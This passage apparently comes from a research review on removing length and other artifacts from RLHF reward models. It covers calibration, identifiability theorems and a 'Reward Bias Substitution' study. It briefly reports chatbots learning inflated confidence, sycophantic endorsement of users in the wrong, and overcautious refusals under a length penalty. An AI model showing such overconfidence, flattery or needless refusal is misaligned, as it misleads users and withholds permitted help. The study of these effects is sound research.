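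Calibration reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled, the measure it was designed to improve. But much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, which the fitted curve includes. Subtracting the whole curve therefore lowers the scores of long responses too much when comparing answers to the same prompt. After calibration, three reward models that had favoured longer answers favoured shorter ones, and in two of them the new preference was stronger than the old one.

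### Separating wanted from unwanted factors

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems that give a mathematical guarantee for one way of removing artifacts from reward models. It treats a response as the product of hidden factors, only some of which should affect the reward. These wanted factors are identifiable if enough data would determine them, up to a reversible change in how they are written down. The reward model then learns from the wanted factors alone.

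The first theorem requires a label for the artifact, such as the length of each response. It also assumes that the text determines the hidden factors exactly, and that changing the label changes the probability of every combination of factors that includes an unwanted factor. Under these conditions, everything that is statistically independent of the label can be recovered.

This method can discard useful qualities because they are often not independent of length. If complete answers tend to be longer, completeness depends on the length label, so the method removes it as unwanted. The method does guarantee independence from length, but that is a poor definition of quality.

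The second theorem uses several raters instead of a label for the artifact. Each rater responds to some of the hidden factors, and the method recovers the factors that all of them share. If one rater responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, the method keeps 3 and 4. The method requires each rater's reward to be a weighted sum of the factors, and the raters' weights to vary enough to distinguish one factor from another. The shared factors are the wanted ones only if every rater responds to all the wanted factors and no artifact influences every rater.

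Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish an artifact that affects every rater from a real preference. If every rater favored confident answers, for example, the method would treat that as something people want. The method would also discard real preferences that only some raters have, such as the minority preference for paragraphs over lists. Choosing raters from varied backgrounds would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

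*Reward Bias Substitution* adds that preference data can't confirm the causal structure these theorems assume, and that the experiments were small or synthetic. The invariance method of Ye and colleagues reduced the correlations between reward and three measured shortcuts almost to zero, but *Reward Bias Substitution* objects that nobody checked whether reliance on other shortcuts had changed.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

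*Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) argues that this omission is a general problem. When training suppresses a bias in one feature, the bias may reappear in another that often accompanies the first.

Suppose raters add 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer answer and have no preference for lists, but length and lists have a correlation of 0.6 and the same variance. A reward model with enough data gives length a weight of 0.5 and lists a weight of zero. Suppose developers then try to remove the length bias by adding many ties that differ only in length. The weight on length falls toward zero, but the weight on lists rises to as much as 0.3, because lists are now the best available predictor of the choices raters made based on length.

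Correcting for one artifact can also strengthen another without any retraining of the reward model. Suppose the reward favours both length and stated confidence, but the chatbot's longer answers tend to sound less confident. Training for length then limits how confident the answers become. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward removes that limit, so confidence rises even though its weight in the reward hasn't changed.

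To look for this in practice, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot against the Skywork Llama reward model using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to each prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and repeated each condition with four random seeds. Then they gave the chatbot trivia questions and asked it for the probability that each of its answers was correct.

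| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned after an objection | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and seemed successful judging only by length and multiple-choice accuracy. But the chatbot became much worse at trivia and slightly more confident, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty must have caused these problems.

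The researchers conclude that the pressure to write longer answers became pressure to express more confidence. The evidence for that part is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. The results would look much the same if the penalty had made the chatbot worse at answering trivia questions and only slightly changed its tone. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

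The researchers have not yet shown that, among answers of equal length, this reward model gives higher scores to those that state more confidence. They expect that it does, partly because reward models tend to penalise hedging. Penalising a harmless feature as heavily as length would show whether the effect is specific to the length penalty or would result from any strong penalty.

When length is penalised, other features could also take its place. The researchers examined 14,375 responses by eight chatbots to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the chatbot and the prompt, so a length penalty could favour endorsement. In the training experiment, however, how often the chatbot abandoned correct answers showed no clear trend, though that is a different kind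 of sycophancy. The paper also cites Miao and colleagues, whose chatbots drifted into overcautious refusals when trained with a length penalty.

### Why a fixed test can miss the problem

Most benchmarks for reward models use a fixed set of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, even if the benchmark's developers know the true quality of every response.

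The proof uses one reward model, one repair and one test set, so the test scores are the same for all four starting chatbots. The chatbots differ in how length relates to quality in their responses. Removing the reward for length improves the trained chatbot if the starting chatbot's longer responses tend to be worse, but harms it if they tend to be better. A second artifact may also shift, depending on how it varies with length.

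The paper defines substitution more broadly than the name suggests, counting any change in another artifact, including a decrease. In the proof's example, the second artifact becomes less common, which a developer would probably welcome. Reversing the sign of one correlation makes the second artifact more common and leaves the rest of the proof intact, so the objection applies more to the name than to the theorem.

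The theorem shows that fixed tests can fail, but not that they usually do. The paper cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which benchmark accuracy predicted the results of optimisation fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Benchmark accuracy is therefore useful for choosing between reward models, but those with similar accuracy still led to quite different results.

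The researchers also reviewed 30 published repairs. For five, they found evidence that quality had fallen in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from their own tests of editing and calibration. Studies of another 12 reported better responses after optimisation but tracked too few other biases to rule out substitution. Studies of the remaining 13 did not isolate the repair's effect on the quality of the optimised responses. None of the studies measured whether confidence had changed. The published results therefore don't show whether most of the repairs succeeded or failed.

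The paper recommends applying the repaired reward model to at least two starting chatbots, through best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. This test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. The test also needs a standard of quality independent of the one used to train the reward model, because a judge with the same biases would accept the same mistakes.
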